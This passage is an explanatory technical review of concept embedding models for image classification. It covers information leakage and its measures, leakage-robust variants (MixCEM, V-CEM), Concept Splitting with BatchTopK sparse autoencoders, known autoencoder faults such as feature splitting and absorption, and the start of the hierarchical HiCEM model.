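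High accuracy alone doesn't prove that each vector holds its own digit. The model computes both vectors from the same **h**, which describes the whole picture, so the first vector could hold the entire sum and the second nothing useful. But Hill and colleagues recovered single digits, such as "the top digit is 6", when they split the embeddings, so the embeddings encode at least some of the digit identities.

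The sum is a much finer label than "greater than 3", and the other datasets combine coarse concepts with fine task labels in the same way. How far the task label settles the fine concepts varies:

| Dataset | Task label | Does the task label settle the fine concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPES | Shape, its colour and the background colour | Yes, completely |
| CUB (birds) | Species | Yes in training, because of the majority vote within each species |
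| AwA2 (animals) | Kind of animal | Apparently, since the annotations seem to belong to classes |
| MNIST-ADD | Sum of two digits | Only for the sums 0 and 12 |
| PseudoKitchens | Recipe | For some ingredients |
| ImageNet | Object class | No fine concept labels to compare with |

For the bird images, Hill and colleagues copied the label processing of the original bottleneck models, including the majority vote. They replaced each body part's colours with "light" and "dark" and withheld the exact colours. But anyone who knows a photograph shows a cardinal can look up the exact colours in the training labels. They describe AwA2 as having 50 animal classes, each annotated with concepts such as "stripes" and "hooves", which suggests that all zebra pictures have the same labels. On ImageNet, even the coarse labels come from the task label, because Hill and colleagues used WordNet, a database that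 arranges words by meaning, to mark every image with the broader categories of its class, such as "plant" or "tool".

Hill and colleagues write that their method needs only coarse concept labels, but it also needs fine task labels, which a classifier needs anyway. These task labels limit what the results on birds and animals can show, since a method could recover many of the withheld concepts by grouping classes. They also reduce the amount of labelling work the method saves. If all photographs of a species share their concept labels, a person can fill in the fine concepts once per species. For 200 species and 312 attributes, this would take 62,400 entries instead of 3.7 million.

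PseudoKitchens is the more demanding test, because its ingredients vary within a recipe. A fruit salad contains a random selection of fruit, so the label "fruit salad" doesn't determine whether there are apples in the picture. Some of the finer detail does help to predict the recipe, since banana bread always contains a banana, chips always contain potatoes, and carbonara always contains spaghetti. But of the 12 ingredients that Hill and colleagues relabelled as "fruit", "vegetables" or "pasta", only these three and the onion are a fixed part of some recipe, while the other eight appear only by random selection. If a CEM's vectors for "contains fruit" separate apples from pears, the recipe label is very unlikely to be the reason.

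The other possible source is the backbone. Hill and colleagues used a frozen CLIP model, which had been trained on images and text long before anyone chose these concepts. Its vector **h** may therefore already distinguish apples from pears. The CEM's layers could discard that difference, since the training objective doesn't favor keeping it, but they don't have to.

Evidence suggests that networks often keep such detail. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) examines neural collapse, in which the vectors in a network's last layer seem to shrink to a single point per label late in training. This would erase any differences within a label. The researchers merged the ten classes of a standard photograph dataset into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until it converged. The vectors appeared to collapse, but the researchers could still reconstruct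 the original ten classes by clustering the small variation that remained, without using any labels.

The training labels in this experiment did not distinguish the two halves of a pair, so the distinction must have come from the images. This supports the idea that a vector for "contains fruit" can encode the kind of fruit even if the task doesn't require it. But the network was an ordinary classifier without concept embeddings, and whole classes of photographs probably differ more than an apple and a pear on a crowded worktop.

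Researchers could separate the two sources by training a CEM with a task label as coarse as its concepts, such as "sum greater than 6", and checking which digits they can still recover. Hill and colleagues always kept the original, fine-grained task labels, so their experiments don't show how well splitting would work without them.

### The same information counted as leakage

Sub-concepts in a parent concept's vector count as leakage, since they go beyond whether the parent is present. Researchers now usually distinguish two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, the representation carries more information about the task label than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it carries more information about another concept than the two concepts' true labels share. For a concept *C*, its learned representation *Ĉ* and the task label *Y*, task leakage means that

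$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another.

In MNIST-ADD, the uncertainty about the sum is 3.50 bits. Learning whether the first digit is greater than 3 removes 0.37 bits, and learning the digit itself removes 0.70. A vector that identifies the first digit perfectly and contains nothing else therefore has task leakage of 0.33 bits, the difference between the two. By this definition, a model can't hold useful sub-concepts in the embedding of a parent concept without task leakage.

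Some of the information that leaks into a concept's embedding is not a sub-concept. Debole and colleagues describe a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps predict "male". Someone who corrects "young" has no reason to expect this to affect a team name. The CEM architecture doesn't prevent such leakage because it computes all concept vectors from the same **h**, and any of them can encode whatever helps the task.

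*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) concludes that CEMs may be even less interpretable than ordinary CBMs, because their richer vectors tend to amplify leakage. It cites *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) for a formal version of this criticism.

Concepts represented by single numbers also leak information, and the results on the SHAPES dataset show how much. Each picture contains one of four shapes in one of four colours, on a background in one of the three remaining colours, which gives 48 classes. The five training concepts record only whether the shape is a polygon, whether it is light or dark, and whether the background is light or dark, so they have at most 8 possible states. If all classes are equally frequent, a model that receives only the true states can classify at most 8 in 48 pictures correctly, or about 17%.

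The concept bottleneck model of Hill and colleagues classified 78% of examples correctly. It also predicted the five concepts almost perfectly, so errors in those predictions can't have carried much of the information missing from the concept labels. Even if the model had used its five outputs as an arbitrary yes-or-no code, the 32 possible combinations could identify only 67% of the classes. The remaining accuracy must come from the exact values of the outputs, which might differ slightly between triangles, squares and hexagons.

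On SHAPES, the CEM scored 89%, the same as the ordinary network, so its vectors carried more information than the CBM's scalar concepts. But the CBM was already far above its ceiling on SHAPES, while on MNIST-ADD, with the same weight on the concept penalty, it stayed below its ceiling. Scalar concepts can evidently leak a lot of information on one task and hardly any on another, and nobody seems to have explained why the two tasks differ.

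Several researchers have tried to measure leakage directly. Skirzyński and colleagues compared four kinds of model using one measure of task leakage and one of inter-concept leakage. The CEM scored 0.098 for task leakage and 0.024 for inter-concept leakage, about twice the CBM's scores of 0.052 and 0.012. A probabilistic relative of the CEM leaked the most. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. One model scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not guarantee that the answer depends on the concepts.

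Debole and colleagues use a measure that avoids estimating information in bits. They order the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. They then take the first concept, the first two, the first three and so on, and compare how well the learned values and the true values predict the answer:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k \cdot Z} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell,\, 0)$$

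Here gap<sub>ℓ</sub> is the advantage of the learned values over the true ones for the first ℓ concepts, and *Z* is a scaling factor. Concepts that should carry little information about the answer come first, so an advantage there suggests leakage. The score is 0 if the learned values never do better than the true ones, and a score near 1 means heavy leakage.

Measuring leakage in vectors is harder, because the information in many continuous numbers can only be estimated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) designed an estimate for embeddings and tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The estimate followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it. None of these measures distinguishes a sub-concept such as "the first digit is 4" from a stray team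 name. They count either as leakage if it helps predict the answer.

### Corrections on noisy images

The most serious practical evidence against the extra information comes from images that differ from the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added specks of noise to test images and then had a simulated expert correct the concepts, as a radiologist might for a grainy but readable x-ray. CEMs benefited much less from corrections on these images than on clean ones, even when the expert corrected every concept.

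The reason is that a CEM computes **c**⁺ from the noisy **h**. An expert who corrects a concept in a CBM enters a 1, regardless of the image. In a CEM, the correction selects **c**⁺, which makes the label right, but the rest of the vector may be wrong. On a noisy picture of apples, for example, correcting "contains fruit" could bring in a vector that resembles those of bananas. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In their tests, once all concepts were correct, ordinary CBMs were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, while CEMs remained far below their usual accuracy.

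Their remedy, MixCEM, separates each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(\mathbf{x})$$

The fixed part **c̄** is the same for all images, and *r*(**x**) carries the extra information. *H*(*p*) measures the model's uncertainty about the concept. At a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 and the extra information disappears. At 0.99, the uncertainty is about 0.08, so 92% of the extra information remains. This works because models tend to be less certain about concepts in noisy images. Training also penalises wrong answers from the fixed parts alone, so that they are useful without the extra information.

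On clean images, MixCEM was at most about 2 percentage points less accurate than the CEM. On noisy animal pictures, with training labels for only a tenth of the concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's. But with a quarter of the bird concepts and 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy without corrections still fell from 75% to 30%, and the CEM's from 74% to 24%. Even with corrections, MixCEM did not always regain the accuracy it had on clean images.

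De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, go further and remove the image's influence completely when a person makes a correction. Their model learns two fixed centres for each concept, **μ**⁺ for present and **μ**⁻ for absent. For each image, it computes a normal distribution of possible vectors, with mean **μ̂** and variances σ², and draws the concept's vector from it. An additional penalty pulls this distribution towards the centre **μ** that matches the concept:

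$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \Big[\lVert \hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_j - \boldsymbol\mu_j \rVert^2 + \sum_z \big(\sigma_{jz}^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_{jz}^2\big)\Big]$$

The first term grows as the mean moves away from its centre, and the second is zero when every variance is 1. The sums run over the concepts *j* and the entries *z* of each vector. When the penalty's weight is zero, the model behaves like a CEM. As the weight grows, the vectors of all images with the same concept value move closer together and the model approaches a CBM. When a person corrects a concept, the model replaces its vector with the matching centre, which contains nothing from the image.

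De Santis and colleagues blended test inputs with increasing amounts of random noise, then corrected the concepts that the models misclassified. The CEM barely responded to the corrections. V-CEM responded about as well as a CBM, and better than the other embedding models on every dataset except one of film reviews. They tested no other kind of change to the inputs.

They also introduced a cohesiveness score, which measures how tightly a concept's vectors cluster. It first sorts the vectors into two groups, predicted present and predicted absent. For each group, it compares the average distance *a* between vectors in the same group with the average distance *b* to vectors in the other group:

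$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score is the average of this value over both groups and all concepts. De Santis and colleagues measured accuracy and cohesiveness on sums of digits, celebrity faces and restaurant reviews:

| Model | Sums: accuracy | Sums: cohesiveness | Faces: accuracy | Faces: cohesiveness | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: cohesiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear | 44% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.73 | 64% | 0.70 |
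| CEM | 70% | 0.65 | 64% | 0.32 | 80% | 0.33 |
| V-CEM | 73% | 0.85 | 64% | 0.41 | 80% | 0.59 |

De Santis and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of good concept representations, but it can also mean that the embeddings lack the variation Concept Splitting needs. Suppose the vectors for "first digit greater than 3" lie on a line, at 8 for the digit 4, at 10 for 5 and at 12 for 6, while all vectors for smaller digits lie at 0. If 4, 5 and 6 are equally common, the average distance within the "present" group is about 1.8, and the score is 0.91. If the model moves the vectors for all three digits to 10, the score rises to 1, but the digits can no longer be recovered from the vectors. The Concept Alignment Score is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect this loss.

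V-CEM improved cohesiveness least on the celebrity faces, where the model predicts hair colour and sex from concepts such as "smiling" and "young". These concepts don't determine the answer, so the task penalty probably kept the vectors apart. On sums of digits, where the digits were the concepts, the vectors could lose more of their variation without reducing accuracy.

### Can leakage be benign?

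*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a 2026 position paper by the CEM paper's first author, argues that a model can't be accurate without leakage when its concept list is incomplete, as most are. The paper calls leakage benign if the representation contains what the task needs beyond the labelled concepts and keeps each concept's own information in a separate part that a correction can change. For MNIST-ADD, one part of the vector would record whether the digit is greater than 3, and the rest would record which digit it is.

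The paper proposes adding a training penalty for wrong answers when all concepts are set to their true values. RandInt approximates this penalty by correcting some concepts at random, which helps explain why it makes CEMs so responsive to corrections. The penalty also fixed models whose predictions had not responded to corrections. On a bird classification task with only 22 concepts, a hybrid CBM with 500 extra unlabelled numbers became responsive and reached 73% accuracy, compared with 48% for an independently trained CBM, which has little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts equally well. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both models, nearly as many as between two training runs of the independent CBM.

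These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective. They are less convincing on interpretability. The 25-point gain in accuracy comes from 500 unnamed numbers, and comparing the five largest weights reveals little about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The paper argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. But in a CBM that uses only yes-or-no values, those values fully explain each prediction, although more of the predictions are wrong. A doctor and a birdwatcher might reasonably differ on whether the extra accuracy is worth a less complete explanation.

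The paper also sets aside shortcuts, where a model relies on a coincidence in the training data, as a general problem of neural networks. They still matter when looking for sub-concepts. If most training pictures of apples show a wooden table, the vectors for "contains fruit" may split by whether a table is present rather than by the kind of fruit, and the groups would look like sub-concepts until someone checked them.

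Concept Splitting depends on leakage and offers a way to turn some of it into concepts that a person can name and correct. High task accuracy shows that a CEM's vectors contain more than their labels, but only a comparison with withheld labels or human judgement can show whether the extra information consists of sub-concepts. V-CEM and MixCEM make corrections more reliable on noisy images by limiting the image-dependent variation in which sub-concepts would have to lie. Hill and colleagues split only ordinary CEMs, so it is not known whether the more robust models keep enough of that variation for sub-concepts to be found.

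## Concept Splitting: finding sub-concepts in the embeddings

Concept Splitting takes the vectors that a trained CEM computes for one coarse concept and turns the differences among them into new yes-or-no labels, without further human annotation. A second model can then learn the finer concepts from the original training set with these labels added.

The procedure in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* has five steps:

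1. Train a CEM with the coarse concept labels and the task labels.
2. Run it on every training image. For each concept, store the mixed vector **c** and the probability *p* that the concept is present.
3. Divide each concept's vectors into two sets, one for images with *p* above 0.5 and one for the rest.
4. Train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each set.
5. Treat every SAE feature as a candidate sub-concept. Images that activate the feature get the label "yes", and all other images get "no", including every image in the other set.

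### From vegetables to onions

In PseudoKitchens, the training labels record that a scene contains vegetables but not which ones. Step 3 collects the vectors of all scenes in which the CEM detects vegetables. If these vectors differ by vegetable, the SAE may learn a feature that is active mainly on scenes with onions. The numbers below are invented, and the feature counts as active above 0.5.

| Scene | Probability of vegetables | Set | Onion feature | New label "contains onions" |
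|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risotto with onions and carrots | 0.97 | Present | 1.8 | Yes |
| Chips with potatoes | 0.93 | Present | 0.1 | No |
| Fruit salad | 0.04 | Absent | – | No |
| Chilli with a half-hidden onion | 0.41 | Absent | – | No |

The last label is wrong because the CEM missed the vegetables in that scene. The scene's vector therefore went into the wrong set and could not get the onion label. Dividing the images by their human labels would have avoided this error, but Hill and colleagues use the CEM's prediction because it determines which of the CEM's two vectors dominates the mixture. At a probability of 0.41, the stored vector consists mostly of the "absent" vector **c**⁻, so it has little in common with vectors that consist mostly of **c**⁺.

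The division comes from an earlier version of the method, which Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik presented in *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* at a 2024 workshop. A CEM's vectors already form two groups, with and without the concept, so searching all of them at once would probably just rediscover "contains vegetables".

Onions are a rather easy example. Of the four PseudoKitchens recipes that contain vegetables, vegetable pasta, risotto and chilli always include onions, while chips never do. A feature that separates chips from the other three recipes would therefore produce nearly the same labels as a feature that detects onions. Carrots are a better test because they appear only by random selection.

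### Positive and negative sub-concepts

A positive sub-concept occurs only when its parent concept is present, and a negative one only when the parent is absent. Step 5 guarantees this for the new labels. A feature from the "present" set can never get a "yes" in the "absent" set, and the reverse also holds. (The paper's description of this step names the "absent" set twice, evidently a misprint.)

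In MNIST-ADD, the concept "first digit greater than 3" has the digits 4, 5 and 6 as positive sub-concepts and 0, 1, 2 and 3 as negative ones. The method would miss four of the seven digits without the negative set.

However, the guarantee covers only the labels, so a sub-concept need not be a kind of its parent concept. Rice appears only in risotto and chilli, which both contain vegetables, so "contains rice" meets the definition of a positive sub-concept of "contains vegetables", although rice is not a vegetable. Cheese appears in risotto and in carbonara, which has no vegetables. If the vectors for "contains vegetables" also encode cheese, the SAE may learn a cheese feature from the "present" set. Step 5 would then label every carbonara "no" for cheese, even when the cheese is visible.

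In PseudoKitchens a person could notice both cases, because rice and cheese already have their own labels. A new application might have no such labels. *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* offered a workaround, the option to mark all images in the other set as "unsure" when the discovered concept might not be a sub-concept, but Concept Splitting no longer has this option.

### The autoencoder and the BatchTopK rule

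The SAE turns each stored vector **c** into a list of feature activations **f**, then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{c}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ sets most activations to zero and leaves no negative ones. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one dictionary entry, and **b**<sub>dec</sub> is a constant. Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors and kept the number of active features low by penalising the sum of their activations. Such a penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, which makes the reconstruction worse.

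A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This forces it to use the same number of features for a bare table as for a crowded one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the rule. For a batch of *n* inputs, their SAE keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations in the whole batch, however they are distributed. With three images and *k* = 2, it keeps six:

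| Image | Activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded worktop | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| One large onion | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Onion in shadow | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 |

Training minimises the reconstruction error over the batch plus a small extra term:

$$\lVert \mathbf{C} - \hat{\mathbf{C}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

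The extra term prevents features from going permanently unused. Of the features that have been inactive for some time, it trains the 512 with the largest activations to reconstruct what the active features missed. Its weight α is usually 1/32.

The batch rule would be awkward for labelling, because an image's label would depend on which other images happened to be in its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold θ. They take the smallest activation that the rule kept in each batch, which is 0.4 in the example, and average this over many batches. Concept Splitting uses the same threshold, so image *i* gets the label for feature *j* if

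$$\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{c}^{(i)} + b_j > \theta$$

where **w**<sub>*j*</sub> and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> are the feature's weights and constant in the encoder. All features share one threshold, so a feature whose activations are generally weak labels few images.

In tests on two language models, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the models' internal vectors better than TopK SAEs. The number of active features per input ranged from one to more than 80, so the SAEs did use their freedom to vary it. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people can interpret the features, but expect them to be about as interpretable as those of a TopK SAE because the architectures are so similar.

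### More active features than dimensions

Hill and colleagues use concept embeddings of 16 numbers, a dictionary of 12,288 features, and an average of 32 active features per image. They kept the default settings of the code that Bussmann and colleagues had released for language models, whose internal vectors are much longer. The dictionary has 768 times as many features as a concept embedding has numbers. For a vector in GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of the same size would have only 16 times as many, going by the ratios in *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, an online post about the method.

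Hill and colleagues do not discuss this difference or report results with other settings. The reasoning below is based on their numbers and is not a published finding.

The sparsity rule hardly restricts the SAE, because it allows an average of 32 active features to represent only 16 numbers. A dictionary could rebuild every possible vector perfectly using only 32 entries, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each number. For example, (3, −2, 0, …) would be 3 times the positive entry for the first number plus 2 times the negative entry for the second. This would take at most 16 active features per vector, half the permitted average, but the features would not identify any sub-concepts. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

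In a language model, "sparse" also means that a short list of features describes a long vector, but here the list is longer than the vector. A kitchen scene can contain at most five of the dataset's vegetables, so if about 32 features of "contains vegetables" are active, most of them must respond to something else or duplicate each other.

That leaves sparsity across images. If the SAE uses all its features, each is active on 0.26% of images on average (32 in 12,288). In MNIST-ADD, about 4,300 of the 10,000 training images have a first digit greater than 3, assuming all digits are equally common. An average feature would be active on about 11 of these, while a feature for "the first digit is 6" should be active on about 1,430. The rule permits such broad features. The activation rates of all features have to add up to 32, so 96 features could each be active on a third of the images. But the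 training objective doesn't favour a few broad features over thousands of narrow ones, and the extra term against unused features favours having many narrow ones.

The dictionary also has almost three times as many features as that set has vectors, so the SAE could in principle learn a separate feature for every image. Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion tokens of text, about 81,000 for each of its 12,288 features.

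Concept Splitting could still find sub-concepts. With 12,288 candidates per set, some may match a digit or an ingredient closely even if most do not. But having so many candidates makes the choice among them more important, and it is unclear how much the SAE's training contributes. One could test this by replacing the learned features with 12,288 random directions and counting how many withheld concepts they match. A dictionary of perhaps 64 features, with three or four active, would also be a stricter test of sparsity, and a person could inspect all of it.

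### One flat boundary per sub-concept

The labelling formula imposes another limit because it is a linear classifier. Each feature divides the 16-dimensional space with one flat boundary and labels everything on one side "yes". The method's ability to isolate a sub-concept therefore depends on how the vectors are arranged as well as on the information they contain.

If the vectors for "first digit greater than 3" again lie on a line from zero, in the order 4, 5, 6, a single boundary can separate either 4 or 6 from the other two digits, but it can't isolate 5, which lies between them. The SAE also normalises its inputs, according to the post about BatchTopK. If this means scaling every vector to the same length, the three digits become identical, because they differ only in length. A CEM with 16 numbers per concept has room for better arrangements, but its training doesn't require them.

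Hill and colleagues tested an ideal case by replacing the CEM's vectors with artificial ones, each with a single non-zero entry whose position stood for the digit. Concept Splitting recovered the digits almost perfectly. Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works on any embedding space that encodes the sub-concepts. This seems too strong, because the artificial vectors are arranged as favourably as possible, with one flat boundary enough to separate any digit from the rest. The experiment shows that the SAE can find sub-concepts when each has its own direction.

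### Giving a feature a meaning

An SAE feature is numbered but not named, so a person has to interpret it. They look at its prototypes, which are training images that activate it strongly, and try to work out what the images have in common. If the images all show onions but vary in their other ingredients, kitchens and lighting, "contains onions" is a reasonable name.

Hill and colleagues illustrate this with a feature from MNIST-ADD. They show a random sample of 16 images labelled as having the feature, and in all of them the top digit is evidently a 6. A random sample is better for checking a feature's name than the images with the strongest activations, because it can include borderline cases. The strongest activations may make a feature look more consistent than it is on ordinary images.

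Neither kind of sample includes images on which the feature is inactive. A person who sees 16 sixes can't tell whether the feature is active on all sixes or only on those with a closed loop. To find out, they would also need to see images from the same set that lack the label.

A name can also be too narrow. *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* reports a discovered concept that matched "the second digit is 1", but surprisingly few images with this label had a zero as the first digit. The concept evidently included some information about the first digit that the name leaves out. The researchers suspect that such extra information is one reason correcting the discovered concepts barely improved accuracy in that early version.

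Inspecting every feature by eye is impractical, because at 16 images per feature, a person would have to look at almost 200,000 images for one half of one parent concept. The experiments avoid this by comparing the features with withheld labels or, for ImageNet, by naming them automatically. Without a list of expected sub-concepts or a reliable naming method, a person would first need a way to choose which features to inspect.

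### When one sub-concept becomes several features

SAEs have several known faults, mostly found in work on language models. The most familiar is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L".

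The effect also occurs outside the internal vectors of language models. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports it for SAEs trained on vectors that each represent a whole document. Like concept embeddings, these provide one vector per input.

Concept Splitting is meant to split concepts, but it can split them too finely. Instead of one feature for onions, the SAE may learn one for onions on dark worktops and another for onions beside rice. Each feature's positive labels would be correct, but it would miss most onions. This seems the most likely of the known faults because the dictionary is so large for so few ingredients.

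Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by training a classifier to detect a known property from the single best feature, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they count the property as split. PseudoKitchens has exact labels for every ingredient, so the same test would be straightforward there. Hill and colleagues pair each withheld concept with only one feature, so their results don't show whether two or three together would have matched it better.

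### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to have a clear meaning, but it is inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for the language model Gemma that was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its dictionary entry included part of the direction for "starts with s".

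Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small artificial example with four true features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a more general one, present in 25%. The SAE's general feature became active only when the specific one was absent, and the dictionary entry for the specific feature became the sum of both. The SAE then needs one active feature instead of two whenever the specific one occurs, which lowers the average number of active features for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 with no loss in reconstruction. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested. Wider dictionaries and stricter sparsity made it more common.

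In Concept Splitting, absorption does not affect the parent concept. People supply its label, and the label is the same for nearly all of each SAE's training vectors, so the SAE can represent the concept with the constant **b**<sub>dec</sub> and needs no feature for it. Sub-concepts can still be absorbed. If the "present" set of "contains fruit" yields one feature for apples and another for red apples, the apple feature may be inactive on red apples. The new label "contains apples" would then be "no" for those scenes, and the second model would learn this mistake.

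How often absorption happens is unknown because Hill and colleagues report no test for it. Their very wide dictionary should make it more likely, but allowing 32 active features for 16 numbers could make it less likely, since the SAE gains little by using one fewer feature.

More recent work on images suggests that looser sparsity would not entirely remove the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on vectors from image networks, including the version of CLIP that Hill and colleagues use as a backbone. They linked two features as parent and child if the parent was usually active whenever the child was. For an ordinary TopK SAE, about a third of the features belonged to such a hierarchy, and a parent's children tended to be similar and more specific than the parent.

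The activation strengths were much less orderly. Even when the parent and child features were both active, a stronger child activation often came with a weaker parent activation, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. This matters for Concept Splitting because its threshold θ is fixed. If the red-apple feature weakens the apple feature enough, the apple activation falls below θ and the apple label changes from "yes" to "no". The overall pattern was similar for three image encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how SAEs are trained.

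The encoder still affects what the features mean. One feature trained on CLIP's vectors covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that associate all three with the word "pool". A CEM built on CLIP may inherit such groupings.

Concept Splitting also cannot place red apples a level below apples. It lists both directly under "contains fruit". *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) addresses this limitation with a hierarchical autoencoder.

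### Different features in every run

An SAE can learn different features depending on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. On the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across runs. TopK SAEs varied more than SAEs trained with a penalty on activation strength, even at the same level of sparsity. BatchTopK is closely related to TopK, which suggests that it may also vary more.

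*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It estimates, for each feature, the chance that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. Different runs still found the same low-dimensional regions of the space but divided them into features differently, so the unstable features were not just noise.

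A concept embedding may be particularly prone to this, since it has only 16 dimensions. When more features are active than there are dimensions, many combinations of dictionary entries add up to the same vector, and the data alone can't determine which is right.

Hill and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with three random seeds, and the average scores hardly changed, so each run produced features that matched withheld concepts about equally well. They did not check whether the runs produced the same features. Someone who uses the method without a list of expected concepts might therefore get a different set of sub-concepts to name from a second run. One precaution would be to train several SAEs on the same stored vectors and keep only the features that recur. With vectors this short, the extra training should take little computation.

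### Clusters instead of features

Researchers were already searching for hidden groups within coarse classes before Concept Splitting. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni and colleagues (2020) estimated unlabelled subclasses by clustering an ordinary classifier's internal vectors within each class. They wanted to make the classifier more reliable on subclasses where it did badly, so the clusters did not need names.

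*Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* clustered the vectors of a CEM with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and turned the largest cluster into a new concept. It then trained a new CEM from scratch with this concept included. The aim was for the other embeddings to stop encoding this concept, so that clustering them would reveal a different one. Finding ten concepts this way took about 14 hours on the animal dataset. Concept Splitting instead extracts all its candidates from one CEM.

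Hill and colleagues also describe a clustering variant of Concept Splitting that replaces the SAE with TURTLE, a method from *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024). TURTLE looks for groups that simple classifiers can separate by the widest possible margin in the vector spaces of several models at once. Hill and colleagues therefore train two CEMs, one with a CLIP backbone and one with DINOv2, an image network trained without text. A grouping that is clear in both spaces is less likely to result from a peculiarity of one backbone, such as how CLIP represents a pool.

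The variant first selects the images for which both CEMs predict that the parent concept is present, and separately those for which both predict that it is absent. Images with conflicting predictions get "no" for every new sub-concept. The variant then runs TURTLE on each set with different numbers of clusters and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette. An image's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The cohesiveness score of De Santis and colleagues has the same formula. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the silhouette is 0.75. The average is high when clusters are compact and far apart.

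Each image belongs to exactly one cluster, so the sub-concepts in a set are mutually exclusive. This suits MNIST-ADD, where the first digit can't be both 4 and 5, but not vegetables, which can appear in the same scene. If one cluster stands for onions and another for carrots, one of the labels will be wrong for a scene with both. The recipes also allow 17 different combinations of the five vegetables, and TURTLE may well group the scenes by recipe or by common combinations, in which case no cluster would mean "contains carrots". SAE features don't have this problem, because several can be active on the same image. Consistent with this, clustering scores higher on birds and the SAE scores slightly higher on kitchens.

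Hill and colleagues prefer the SAE partly because it needs less computing. The clustering variant has to rerun TURTLE for every possible number of clusters, and several of its clusters may match the same withheld concept. But clustering can produce a list of sub-concepts short enough for a person to inspect in full, while the SAE produces 12,288 candidates for each set.

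## How a HiCEM builds a concept from its sub-concepts

The second model learns from both the human labels and those from Concept Splitting. It could be another CEM with a longer list of concepts, like the one Hill and colleagues used in *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it*, but that list would still be flat, so nothing in the model would relate apples to fruit.

The Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), introduced in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, builds a concept's vector from the vectors of its sub-concepts. For example, it computes a vector for each kind of fruit and uses these to build the vector for "contains fruit".

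### From an image to the fruit vector

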